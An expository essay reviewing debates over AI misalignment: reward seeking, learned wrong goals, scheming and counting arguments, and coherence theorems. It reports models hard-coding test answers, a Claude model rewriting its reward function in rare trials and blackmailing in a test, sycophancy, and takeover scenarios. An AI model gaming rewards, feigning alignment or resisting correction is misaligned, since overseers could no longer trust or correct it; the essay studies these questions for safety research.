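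Barnett's complaint was about putting human values into a form that a computer can use, which people have to do before a superintelligence exists that could work out the answer. He did not accuse MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values. If GPT-4 can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, people already have something close to the function that the user of the Outcome Pump needed. Developers would still have to make an AI care about that function's outputs, but pointing to an existing function is simpler than specifying all of human value.

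Barnett cited a talk by Yudkowsky as evidence that MIRI had once counted this step among the main difficulties. In the talk, Yudkowsky explained why alignment should be expected to be hard, using a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong utility function. The AI in the fable understands English, so the fable supports both Barnett's and MIRI's accounts of what the argument was about. The older texts made both points, and language models have weakened only the one about writing values down.

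The point about caring rests on a difference between beliefs and preferences. An AI with false beliefs about chemistry will get its experiments wrong, and the faulty reasoning behind those beliefs will probably cause errors in other subjects. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can predict experiments and markets as well as one that cares about it. Defenders of the classic reply conclude that becoming generally competent will give an AI true beliefs but not good preferences.

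Critics answered that training can correct preferences just as directly. If half of the training examples reward considerate behaviour, training penalizes a network as much for getting those wrong as for getting the chemistry wrong. The defenders then imagined an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and has worked out that it can calculate more of them if it acts as its trainers wish. This AI would also score perfectly on the examples that reward considerate behaviour.

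This reply doesn't require a maximizer, only that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist can understand a victim very well without sharing the victim's wishes. But the reply shows only that an AI *might* not care what people want. To show that a trained AI would want something harmful, the defenders need one of the other three replies.

### It would seize its reward

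Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, and each press sends the robot a reward. A clever robot might work out that the button controls the reward, take it, and press it forever while keeping everyone else away. Researchers call this wireheading. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement-learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He expected such systems to wirehead as they became more intelligent, and concluded that reinforcement learning looked like an unpromising way to give an AI good values.

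Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, called this passage nonsense. By then, reinforcement learning was one of the main ways of making language models behave, and Turner knew of no case of it producing a system that deliberately tried to maximize its reward. He had believed something similar to the passage while writing a doctoral thesis on the subject, and he regretted the thousands of hours that belief had led him to spend on theorems about power-seeking.

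#### What reward does in training

Turner had set out his reasons in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target." The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, the algorithms that developers have used most often to fine-tune language models.

Suppose one adjustable number, θ, sets the chance that a robot puts a piece of trash in the bin, by the formula 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the chance is 50%. The robot bins the trash, someone gives it a reward, and the algorithm applies this rule:

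change in θ = learning rate × reward × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chance rises with θ, and at this point it is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1:

- a reward of 0 leaves θ at 0 and the chance at 50%
- a reward of 1 moves θ to 0.5 and the chance to 62%
- a reward of 2 moves θ to 1 and the chance to 73%

The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier that determines how far the algorithm pushes the network toward repeating what it has just done. Practical versions use the difference between the actual and predicted reward, which plays the same role. The rule includes no step that informs the network that a reward exists or instructs it to want one.

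Turner then argued that when the robot bins the trash, training strengthens the processes active in its network at the time, which are recognising trash and moving an arm. If the network contains no thoughts about reward at that stage, training has none to strengthen. If the robot later becomes clever enough to discover the button, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to do so again and to put away less trash. A robot that cares about putting away trash therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as people may avoid a drug because they know it would be intensely rewarding.

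Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, also argued that training makes language models very good at predicting text, but that they don't take creative opportunities to make text easier to predict. Pope compared them to water, which settles at the lowest point it can reach but never digs out a lakebed to get lower. He later conceded that he had overstated the parallel claim about the human brain, because people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. He still thought few people cared much about predicting what they would see next.

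#### Two arguments from theory

According to textbook theorems, some learning algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward. One such algorithm stores a value for every situation and repeatedly passes the value of good situations back to the situations that lead to them. If an enormous reward lay on the other side of the world, its value would eventually reach the agent's current situation, and the agent would set off towards it. Turner replied that these theorems assume an agent that explores everything. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, so nobody trains robots that way.

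Another argument is that training selects for high reward, so it should select for agents that want reward. But if the robot gets reward exactly when it bins trash, selecting for reward equally selects for binning trash, so selection alone favours neither motive over the other. Turner added that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue genetic fitness as a goal.

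He relies on a classic argument to explain why the robot leaves the button alone. The robot is protecting its present goal, which is one of the tendencies Omohundro predicted. Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that an AI might still want control of the button to stop people from changing its values. So a planner that doesn't care about reward might do what Bostrom feared.

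#### Objections and evidence

Critics said the essay covered too narrow a class of systems. Some programs search for actions that score well under a reward function and take the best they find, so reward is their target. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, chooses moves by looking ahead in roughly this way. Turner accepted that an idealized reward-maximizing agent would wirehead, but doubted that any real training process approaches that ideal. Others thought few specialists made the mistake the essay attacked, since they already distinguished between what the training algorithm increases and the trained network's goals.

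By 2025, Turner had weakened one part of his own case. The 2022 argument depended on a network learning about reward late, after it has acquired other interests. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore have thoughts about reward from the start, which training could strengthen. Training on a wide range of tasks might have a similar effect. If a model is rewarded for solving mazes, writing sonnets and fixing code, reward is one of the few things those tasks have in common, although doing what the user asked is another.

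Many people took cheating by language models in 2025 as proof that Turner had been wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, regularly cheated on coding tasks. A typical trick is to write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests without solving the problem. This is usually called reward hacking, which *Against proxy* (2026), a philosophy paper, lists separately from wireheading. In reward hacking, a simplified reward function leads to behaviour that nobody wanted, whereas in wireheading the agent manipulates the reward itself.

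A model that has learned shortcuts because similar shortcuts earned reward in training need not be aiming at reward itself. To find out whether it is, one would have to make it choose between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. The closest thing to such a test is a 2024 Anthropic study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. It trained Claude on a series of increasingly blatant chances to game its tasks, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

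That is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't produce wireheaders by default. It is weaker evidence about whether models value reward, since a model could value reward and still not tamper with it. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle this either, because "This will get a higher reward" may express a goal or may loosely mean that an answer is good. Turner considered reward-seeking more likely in 2025 than in 2022. He said he would be proved wrong if a system from ordinary training chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

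Unlike the other three replies, Bostrom's specified what the AI would want, so he could predict what it would do. But his prediction depends on the AI caring about little except reward and wanting as much of it, as securely, as it can get. A model that cares somewhat about reward, but also about its users and its work, might cheat on a test without trying to take over the company that trained it.

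### It would learn to want something else

Yudkowsky has relied more on a different argument, which he often illustrates with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want tasty food, friendship and sex, and who use contraception. In the 2023 podcast interview that Pope criticized, Yudkowsky's example was ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to like honey and cooked gazelle, but many people now prefer ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than any food those ancestors could find. Similarly, training an AI to be good might produce one that wants something else.

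Pope answered by explaining how a person comes to like ice cream. Ancestors who ate more sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so evolution produced brains with circuits that deliver a reward when those substances reach the tongue. When a modern child eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the child becomes more inclined to seek it out. If the circuits did not fire, the child would not acquire the taste. Pope's advice for AI developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

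He also thought the usual analogy compared the wrong things. Pope divided every learning system into three levels:

| What the level does | In people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genes | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has picked up | Connections between brain cells | The network's weights |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | The network's activations |

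Evolution works on the top level, while training an AI changes the middle level directly. Children do not inherit what their parents learned through their genes, so they have to learn it again from their surroundings. A prehistoric hunter and a modern ice-cream eater are therefore like two networks that developers trained with similar code on different data, so it is no surprise that they want different things. The worry about AI, however, is that a single network will behave well in training and badly afterwards. Pope developed this objection in an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly advance further than its good behaviour does. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, the essay won a first prize of $50,000 from the funder Open Philanthropy.

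Pope also argued that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it. A language model does have concepts of honesty and human welfare during training. The same fact made Turner more worried about reward. A model trained on most of the internet already has many concepts that training could turn into motives, including some that developers want and some that they fear.

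The distinction between the levels is sound, and it makes the analogy a much weaker forecast. The worry remains, though, because researchers have seen single networks learn the wrong goal. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of each level. The program learned to run to the right, and it did not go after the coin when the researchers moved it. Randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem. That is encouraging for Pope, but the fix was easy because the researchers knew which detail of the training games to change.

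Pope's advice is also hard to follow, as he said himself. Another network scores a language model's answers, and nobody knows exactly what raises the score. If flattery does, the model will learn to flatter. One update to ChatGPT made it extremely sycophantic. Pope's account explains such cases well, since it predicts that a model will learn whatever earned reward, but it also implies that a mistake in the reward becomes a fault in the model.

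There is a further gap if an AI continues to learn after its release. It would pick up new tastes from rewards its designers never considered, much as people today acquire a taste for ice cream. A reader of another essay by Pope pointed to South Korea, where women now have 0.78 children on average, as a sign of how far behaviour can depart from what selection once favoured.

#### How far off would the goal be?

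Yudkowsky expects a large miss because the space of possible minds is wide, with all of humanity in one small corner. Pope replied that developers will draw only on a narrow part of that space, because they use a few learning methods that work and data that mostly comes from human writing. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. This suggests that training explores far fewer possibilities than the size of a network implies. The experiment doesn't show that training reaches goals close to human ones, since an image classifier has no goals.

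Yudkowsky's test case in the interview does involve a single-goal agent. He asked how to get an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to its cells, without destroying the world. Pope objected that no one could raise a child to care only about duplicating strawberries, and that a training method that could produce such a mind would be nothing like the one that produces human values. He would train an AI on broad aims with plenty of examples, such as following instructions and doing research, and then ask it to work on the strawberry.

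But the argument that training produces the wrong goal does not depend on the strawberry example. Its main example is humans, who have many goals and maximize none of them. Turner, too, cites evolution as proof that selecting for something need not produce a mind that wants it. Both sides agree that nobody can infer a system's goals from its reward function. They disagree about how close the learned goals will be to the intended ones, and about how much harm a small difference would do. Maximization matters a great deal to the second question, because an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong goal turns a small error into a large one.

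### It would only pretend to be good

The remaining reply is that good behaviour in training proves little. If an AI wants something its trainers would not approve of, and understands that they will change it if they find out, it has a reason to behave perfectly and wait. Researchers call this behaviour scheming, or deceptive alignment.

Many people have wants they keep to themselves, so the possibility is easy to grant. The dispute is over how likely it is, which the literature addressed with a counting argument. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, explained it with three religious figures. Christ wants what God wants. Martin Luther tries to do what the Bible says. Blaise Pascal may want anything, but behaves well because he expects a reward or a punishment later. There is essentially one way to be like Christ, there are several ways to be like Luther, and there are as many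 ways to be like Pascal as there are things to want. On this argument, if all three behave equally well in training, training will probably produce a Pascal.

In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave a careful version of the argument but relied on a looser one. He argued that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up scheming while still earning high reward, and that the possibility deserves substantial weight without some reason to think that training avoids them.

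#### The addition problem

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* with an argument that has the same form but an obviously false conclusion. They based it on an experiment in which researchers taught a neural network to add numbers of up to four digits.

There are 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, such problems, and 19,999 possible answers to each. The researchers trained the network on 992 of the problems. A function that gets all 992 right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, so the number of such functions is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has more than 430 million digits. Exactly one of these functions adds correctly everywhere, and the share that gets even half of the unseen problems right was too small for standard software to calculate. The network did well on problems it had not seen, whereas it would never have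 learned to add if training picked a function at random from all those that fit.

Real networks can learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fit their training examples but failed on others. In a related test, networks of this kind lay close to the one that ordinary training found. They did little better than guessing on new examples, while the ordinary network got 98.5% right. Training is evidently much more likely to find some of the networks that fit the data than others, and a count of possibilities doesn't account for this.

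Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no known reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the edge, 1/2 if one picks a random distance from the centre, and 1/4 if one picks a random midpoint. Counting the goals that lead to pretending raises the same difficulty, because nobody has said what counts as one goal. According to the post, this ignorance should still make people uncertain about what AIs will want.

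Belrose and Pope went further and put the chance that scheming would arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument does not support so low a number, because refuting a reason to expect scheming does not show that it won't happen, and their positive evidence against it was brief.

#### What Carlsmith and Hubinger answered

Carlsmith replied with an analogy in a comment under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Bob went to a restaurant in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think it fairly likely that he ate Chinese food. If they then learn that Bob spent another evening playing golf, although the town has many more cinemas than golf courses, they can see that counting leisure activities would have misled them, but they still know nothing about what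 he likes to eat. Similarly, the fact that networks learn to add does not show whether training favours honest models over scheming ones.

This is fair, but the counting argument can still serve as a guess when there is no better evidence. Carlsmith accepted that limit, and said that real knowledge of what training favours could quickly outweigh the argument. He also said that his estimate applied only to goal-directed models that developers had trained on varied, long tasks. Turner's memo excluded AI that people deliberately train to be agentic. When a reader asked about training a model on the outcomes of its actions for a very long time, until it pursued outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. Part of the disagreement was therefore about which AI systems companies would build.

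Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope should instead have counted the programs that produce each behaviour, and that simple behaviours have many more of them. Suppose a computer file holds 1,000 bits. If a rule for addition takes up 100 of them, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 files contain the rule. If a list of memorized answers takes up 600 bits, only 2^400 files contain the list, and that includes every way of handling new problems. By this count, the network should learn to add, which it does.

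This makes counting a workable method, but the conclusion about scheming then depends on whether a scheming network takes up less room than an honest one. Hubinger agreed that researchers don't understand neural network parameters well enough to do this count. Turner concluded that there was no argument to answer until somebody did it.

Byrnes has since offered a reason to expect a bad result. A network capable of scheming would give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so training data cannot rule out any goal. A design that leaves the goal to chance may also be simpler than one that specifies helpfulness. But he acknowledged that a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling, which takes extra computation. He assumed the AI was already capable of long-term planning and effective deception.

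#### Does pretending require a maximizer?

A schemer needs a goal that reaches beyond its training, an understanding of its situation, and the ability to plan, but it doesn't need to maximize anything. A person who hides an affair meets all three conditions. The counting argument also assumes that the goal is a separate part of the mind, which could hold almost any content while the rest stayed the same. Belrose and Pope call this "goal realism" and reject it. They think an AI learns many habits that depend on the situation, and people may then describe the pattern as a goal.

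Their example of a hospital planning system shows how a system can contain a maximizer without acting like one in the world. One network proposes many plans for an operation, a second estimates the risk that each will lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest risk. This is an explicit search for the best score. More searching would find plans that exploit flaws in the second network, such as one in which staff clean the operating room over and over and never operate, but it would not lead the system to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery.

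The example works because the second network judges plans by their resemblance to past cases. A system that predicted and judged each plan's consequences would be more worrying. Carlsmith made a similar point about people. When someone buys a flight because they want to go to New York, that goal explains the purchase. If future AI systems plan as people do, it makes little difference whether their goals are ultimately made of habits.

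### Can trainers find and remove a bad motive?

In late 2023, Belrose and Pope made a positive case for optimism in *AI is easy to control*. They compared controlling an AI with controlling people or animals. A parent can only reward a child from outside, while an AI's developers can read and change every number in its network, which Belrose and Pope called "white box" access. Developers can also run the same model through any number of controlled experiments. Belrose and Pope argued that training would tend to dismantle a secret plot, because the parts of the network that carried it could do something more useful.

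Soares answered in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them. He thought researchers could probably learn how these networks work eventually. But he expected that knowledge to help companies build more powerful AI before it was good enough to make AI safe.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, pointed out that a person can keep a secret desire for years and think millions of thoughts without the brain erasing it, so the brain's learning process evidently doesn't remove every unused motive. His main objection was that people might not use a good technique even if they had one. Competition and poor coordination could still lead to an AI takeover, and Byrnes would have been pessimistic for that reason alone.

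Belrose replied that the essay's arguments would hold even if future AI did not resemble a language model, as long as developers aligned it by adjusting its internal numbers rather than relying on incentives or instructions alone. Adjusting those numbers is a real advantage over raising children, but it helps correct only faults that show up in the training score, and a perfect schemer produces none. The claim that training would dismantle the schemer's secret motive anyway depends on how networks use their capacity, and Belrose and Pope had no direct test of it.

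### The replies in 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that training produces the wrong goals. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated, practically impossible to predict, and very unlikely to match those of its makers. This argument does not require an AI that maximizes its reward. Of the four replies to "just train it to be good", only the one about seizing the reward needs something close to a maximizer of a known quantity, and the book's central argument does not depend on that reply.

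The other two replies come from the book's discussion of language models. Yudkowsky and Soares regard these models' friendliness as poor evidence of what is going on inside them, because companies trained them repeatedly until they said friendly things. They add that a model might play a nice character for many different reasons, most of which would end badly if the model pursued them hard. That last condition does assume a maximizer, or something like one. Any training process could produce a wrong goal, but whether that goal leads to human extinction depends on how the AI pursues it.

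Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published the most detailed attack on the book's method in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three co-founded the AI company Mechanize and were answering critics who had told them that their work would destroy the world. They repeated Pope's objection to the evolution analogy and added their own example to show that people often do get what they train for. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

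Their larger complaint is that no observation could count against the book's theory. Its online material lists cases of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including a Claude model resorting to blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok praising Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are entirely human. Yet the book treats good behaviour as a possible performance. They compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but shouldn't be believed without specific evidence.

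The charge is strongest against the claim that AI systems are pretending, because if both good and bad behaviour fit that claim, neither can confirm it. The comparison with the cookies is less convincing. People trust a colleague because of long experience with humans, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than their makers. It isn't reassuring that the bad behaviour looks human either, since, as a reader of the critique pointed out, a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be dangerous.

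Barnett and colleagues also reject the idea that engineers will get only one try. According to the book, an AI has to be safe before it becomes strong enough to defeat humanity, because no one could correct a mistake afterwards. They expect AI to pass through many stages before it becomes that strong. An AI as powerful as Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, so people would have a chance to notice problems and fix them. Developers made language models from GPT-1 to GPT-5 far more obedient this way. Whether the method keeps working depends on whether the reply about pretending is right. Repeated testing removes faults that people can see, so it would work well on an AI that openly pursued a wrong goal, but much less well on one that had learned when to hide it.

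## Do coherence arguments show that capable agents will maximize expected utility?

If the AI is only a planner, the reply about limited tasks fails and the reply about the off switch becomes much weaker. Omohundro and Yudkowsky argued that capable AI systems would act like maximizers however people built them. If they were right, these problems with the replies would be unimportant.

Omohundro argued in papers from 2007 and 2008 that an agent that does not maximize expected utility can lose things it values and get nothing in return. He concluded that a capable agent would avoid such losses and so would maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky developed this argument, which people in the field call a coherence argument, in a 2019 essay, "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities".

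### The money pump

Suppose an AI that trades metals prefers zinc to copper, tin to zinc, and copper to tin, and will pay one cent for each swap it likes. It starts with a ton of copper, and a dealer makes three offers:

- zinc for its copper, for one cent
- tin for its zinc, for one cent
- copper for its tin, for one cent

The AI accepts all three offers, so it has a ton of copper again and three cents less than before. If the dealer repeats the offers a thousand times, the AI loses $30. Its preferences form a cycle, which violates the axiom of transitivity.

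The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states only that preferences meeting the four axioms are those of an expected-utility maximizer. To predict how AI systems will behave, one also has to show that breaking any of the axioms exposes an agent to a money pump, and that capable AI systems will not stay exposed. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, laid out the argument this way and added a third premise, that knowing an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps people predict what it will do. If this premise is false, the conclusion may still be true but has little use.

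### Does maximizing expected utility rule anything out?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah attacked the third premise in 2018. He pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and showed how to construct one. For any agent, the function *U*(*h*, *a*) is 1 if the agent would take action *a* after world history *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that ever acted differently would score less. An agent that collects a point at every step might want to prolong its life, so a safer version assigns 1 to the complete histories that the agent's behaviour produces and 0 to all others.

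Shah applied this to a robot that twitches on the floor. If a random number generator drives its motors, the robot doesn't care about resources or its off switch, yet it perfectly maximizes the utility function that the recipe gives it. But a clever robot that was *trying* to twitch as much as possible would want to avoid breaking down. The theorem applies equally to both.

The recipe works because it assigns utility to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. The metal trader ended with the same copper and three cents less, but if it wanted to make those three trades, it spent the money on something it wanted. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They end up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them. A money pump therefore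 shows that an agent has made a mistake only if we already know what the agent cares about.

Shah later added that most of the theorem's axioms concern gambles. In a world where an AI could predict everything with certainty, the theorem would require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If a superintelligent AI would be dangerous in that world too, the danger can't come from the theorem. Shah thought people probably would build AI systems that pursue goals, but he denied that the theorem proved they would. As Grace notes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed with him.

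Ronny Fernandez replied that a system could count as goal-directed if treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. That excludes the twitching robot, because writing out its utility function takes as long as listing its twitches. Shah had already considered and rejected a definition like this. The definition does explain why the maximizer model seems informative for a chess program, since people can predict a great deal of the program's behavior from a very short utility function.

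Defenders of the original argument have since made a different objection. Developers usually train an AI in environments that score its results, and circular trades score poorly. Training would therefore remove a preference for circular trades, even though the theorem permits it. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on a fact about training to establish that the AI will care about outcomes, and Shah's point was that the original argument needs an additional fact of this kind.

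### Coherence as a force

Grace accepted that a coherent agent could behave in any way, but objected that Shah's argument dealt only with what is logically possible. Coherence could still make some behaviours much more likely than others.

Grace also pointed out that behaviour that looks coherent from outside may come from conflicting preferences. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a chat. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay still, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

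Grace's more practical example is an assistant that buys a gym membership. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, $1 more than it first agreed to, and can't attend the morning classes. Shah's recipe would produce a utility function that favours this sequence. But if the assistant actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has wasted the user's money by its own standards.

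Grace described three things that could push such an assistant toward coherence. The assistant might notice the waste and adjust its preferences, its makers might notice and retrain it, or less wasteful assistants might outcompete it. Grace guessed that the new preferences would usually be close to the original ones. For example, an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. It will also get more of what it wants because it will no longer undo its own work. Grace therefore expected coherence to make most agents more goal-directed, in the ordinary sense that worried Shah.

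Grace did not claim to know how strong this force is. Humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still have inconsistent preferences about gambles. The argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences, although its makers would still have a reason to fix behaviour that wasted their money.

This is a better argument than the one Shah attacked, but it supports fewer conclusions about what a coherent AI would want. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change. Similarly, an assistant that wants both to save money and to leave its off switch alone can be coherent if it trades the two off consistently. Removing conflicts between its preferences would not make it care only about money.

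### Can an agent leave some options unranked?

Thornley disputed a different step in 2023. He argued that none of the results alignment authors had cited as "coherence theorems" proves the claim those authors needed, that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey start from axioms about preferences and do not mention bad strategies. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but they restrict degrees of belief, not preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that when an agent receives evidence and then acts, its policy avoids being worse than some alternative only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's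 preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro tried to derive all of expected utility theory from an agent's need to avoid exploitation, but Thornley argued that his derivation overlooked completeness.

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. This is a stronger requirement than it may seem, because an agent forced to choose between two options might neither prefer one nor be indifferent. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) illustrates the difference with ice cream. Suppose you have no preference between pistachio and mint, and you like chocolate chips. If you are indifferent, adding chocolate chips to the mint will make you prefer it to the pistachio. But you might still have no preference between pistachio and mint with chips, even though you prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley calls this a preferential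 gap. No utility function can describe it, because pistachio would need the same utility as both plain mint and mint with chips, which have different utilities.

#### A pump for incomplete preferences

An agent with a gap in its preferences may be open to a money pump. For example, an agent might prefer mint with chips (A) to plain mint (A-minus) but be unable to rank pistachio (B) against either. It starts with A.

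- Someone offers B in exchange for A. The agent has no preference, so it might accept.
- Someone then offers A-minus in exchange for B. The agent again has no preference, so it might accept.

If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with plain mint when it could have kept the chocolate chips. But it is free to refuse either trade, whereas the metal trader was acting on its preferences every time it paid.

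Thornley therefore proposed a rule that the agent never takes an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent gives up A for B, it has turned down A, so it will refuse A-minus. The rule blocks every pump of this kind. It also never makes the agent go against its own preferences, provided that the agent knows which offers are coming, can work out what it would do later, and has definite preferences that are transitive. Under those conditions, the agent will give up A only if it can later reach something no worse than A, so an acceptable option will still be available when the later choice arrives.

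Gustafsson, who wrote *Money-Pump Arguments*, and some other philosophers consider such a rule irrational, because a choice between B and A-minus should not depend on what the agent has turned down. Thornley replies that this doesn't matter to an engineer, because an agent can clearly make a plan and stick to it, and people who want an AI to do so need only train it that way. The objection to the pump for completeness also affects Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms, which all assume completeness.

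#### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he could easily complete the theorem. Whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him build a money pump, and the agent would have no reason to object. He also asked for a concrete example of an incoherent agent whose strategy is not worse by its own standards. He pointed out that a rock doesn't maximize anything and nobody can exploit it, but that it is of no interest to anyone who wants to predict a powerful AI.

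Thornley replied that an agent that can't rank A against B need not resemble a rock, which one can describe as indifferent to everything. Such an agent could be arbitrarily powerful and arbitrarily good at steering the future.

For example, an agent might prefer one basket of fruit to another only if it contains at least as many apples, at least as many bananas, and more of one of them. The agent starts with two apples and two bananas, and a dealer offers it a banana for an apple. It can't rank the two baskets, so it might accept, which leaves it with one apple and three bananas. The dealer then offers an apple for two bananas. Accepting would leave the agent with two apples and one banana, which is worse than the basket it started with, so under the rule it refuses. It may accept many other trades, but the dealer can never leave it with a basket that is worse than one it gave up. The agent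 acts on definite preferences, but no single exchange rate between apples and bananas describes them.

Another commenter accepted this but suspected that such an agent would differ only slightly from a maximizer. Thornley agreed about an agent with a single gap, but pointed out that an agent could have many gaps and might then behave quite differently from a maximizer.

#### Would it be better off filling the gaps?

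The alignment researcher John Wentworth had earlier suggested thinking of an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each of which can veto a trade. In the fruit example, one member wants apples and the other wants bananas. No dealer can exploit the committee, because it keeps what it has unless both members agree to a trade.

In 2023, however, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the committee misses opportunities. Suppose the committee has two apples and two bananas, and knows that tomorrow a dealer will make one of two offers, each with a 50% chance:

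- three bananas for one apple, which would leave it with one apple and five bananas
- three apples for one banana, which would leave it with five apples and one banana

If each member vetoes the trade that would leave it worse off, the committee keeps two apples and two bananas. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, they average three of each, so both members gain. A committee that made the best agreements for every offer it might receive would end up applying a single exchange rate between apples and bananas, as a maximizer with complete preferences would.

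This gives an agent a reason to complete its preferences, and Thornley's rule doesn't remove it, because the rule prevents losses but not missed gains. But the argument assumes that both members care about averages and can foresee the kinds of offers they will get. It also assumes that the committee keeps what it has when it can't decide. Thornley prefers to say that an agent without a preference chooses at random, partly because in some choices nothing counts as the current state of affairs. An agent that tossed a coin to decide on tomorrow's offer would expect two and a half of each fruit, which is better than two but worse than three.

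Sami Petersen has published a formal account of how an agent can keep its incomplete preferences without becoming exploitable. This account and Thornley's rule answer the claim that such agents *must* lose. Wentworth's argument still supports the weaker claim that they can often gain by changing.

### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

Even if every axiom had its own money pump, AI systems might not avoid them all. Bales argues that not every axiom does, because nobody has found a pump for continuity. Consider an agent that will pay one cent to escape any risk of some dreaded outcome, however small the risk. This violates continuity and may seem foolish, but each payment reduces the agent's risk, so it has no guaranteed loss. An AI built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

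Bales is less sure than Thornley that the money-pump argument for completeness fails. He suspects it works for his purpose, which is to model how an AI behaves rather than describe how it decides. He mainly doubts the second premise, that a capable AI will not be exploitable.

Many successful organizations are exploitable in theory. Suppose the three directors of a company vote on three plans:

- Alice and Bob prefer X to Y
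- Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z
- Carol and Alice prefer Z to X

A board that votes may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even if each director's ranking is consistent. An outsider could in principle charge the company for each switch between options and lead it back to where it started. Companies face strong competition and still let their boards vote, so either this weakness rarely costs them much or voting has advantages that make up for it.

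To exploit an AI's circular preferences, someone has to know about them and control the goods they involve. Even then, there may be easier ways to take its money. A fraudster can lie to it, and an investor who knows the stock market better can profit at its expense. Meeting the axioms does not protect an AI against either. Bales adds that the work of making an AI's preferences perfectly consistent could instead go into teaching it about the stock market.

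An AI with circular preferences might not want to fix them. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and can build a successor that prefers A to C instead, which removes the cycle. The successor would pay to get A instead of C, which the original AI would see as paying to make things worse, because it prefers C to A. This weakens the first of Grace's three routes to coherence, in which an agent notices that its preferences conflict and reforms them.

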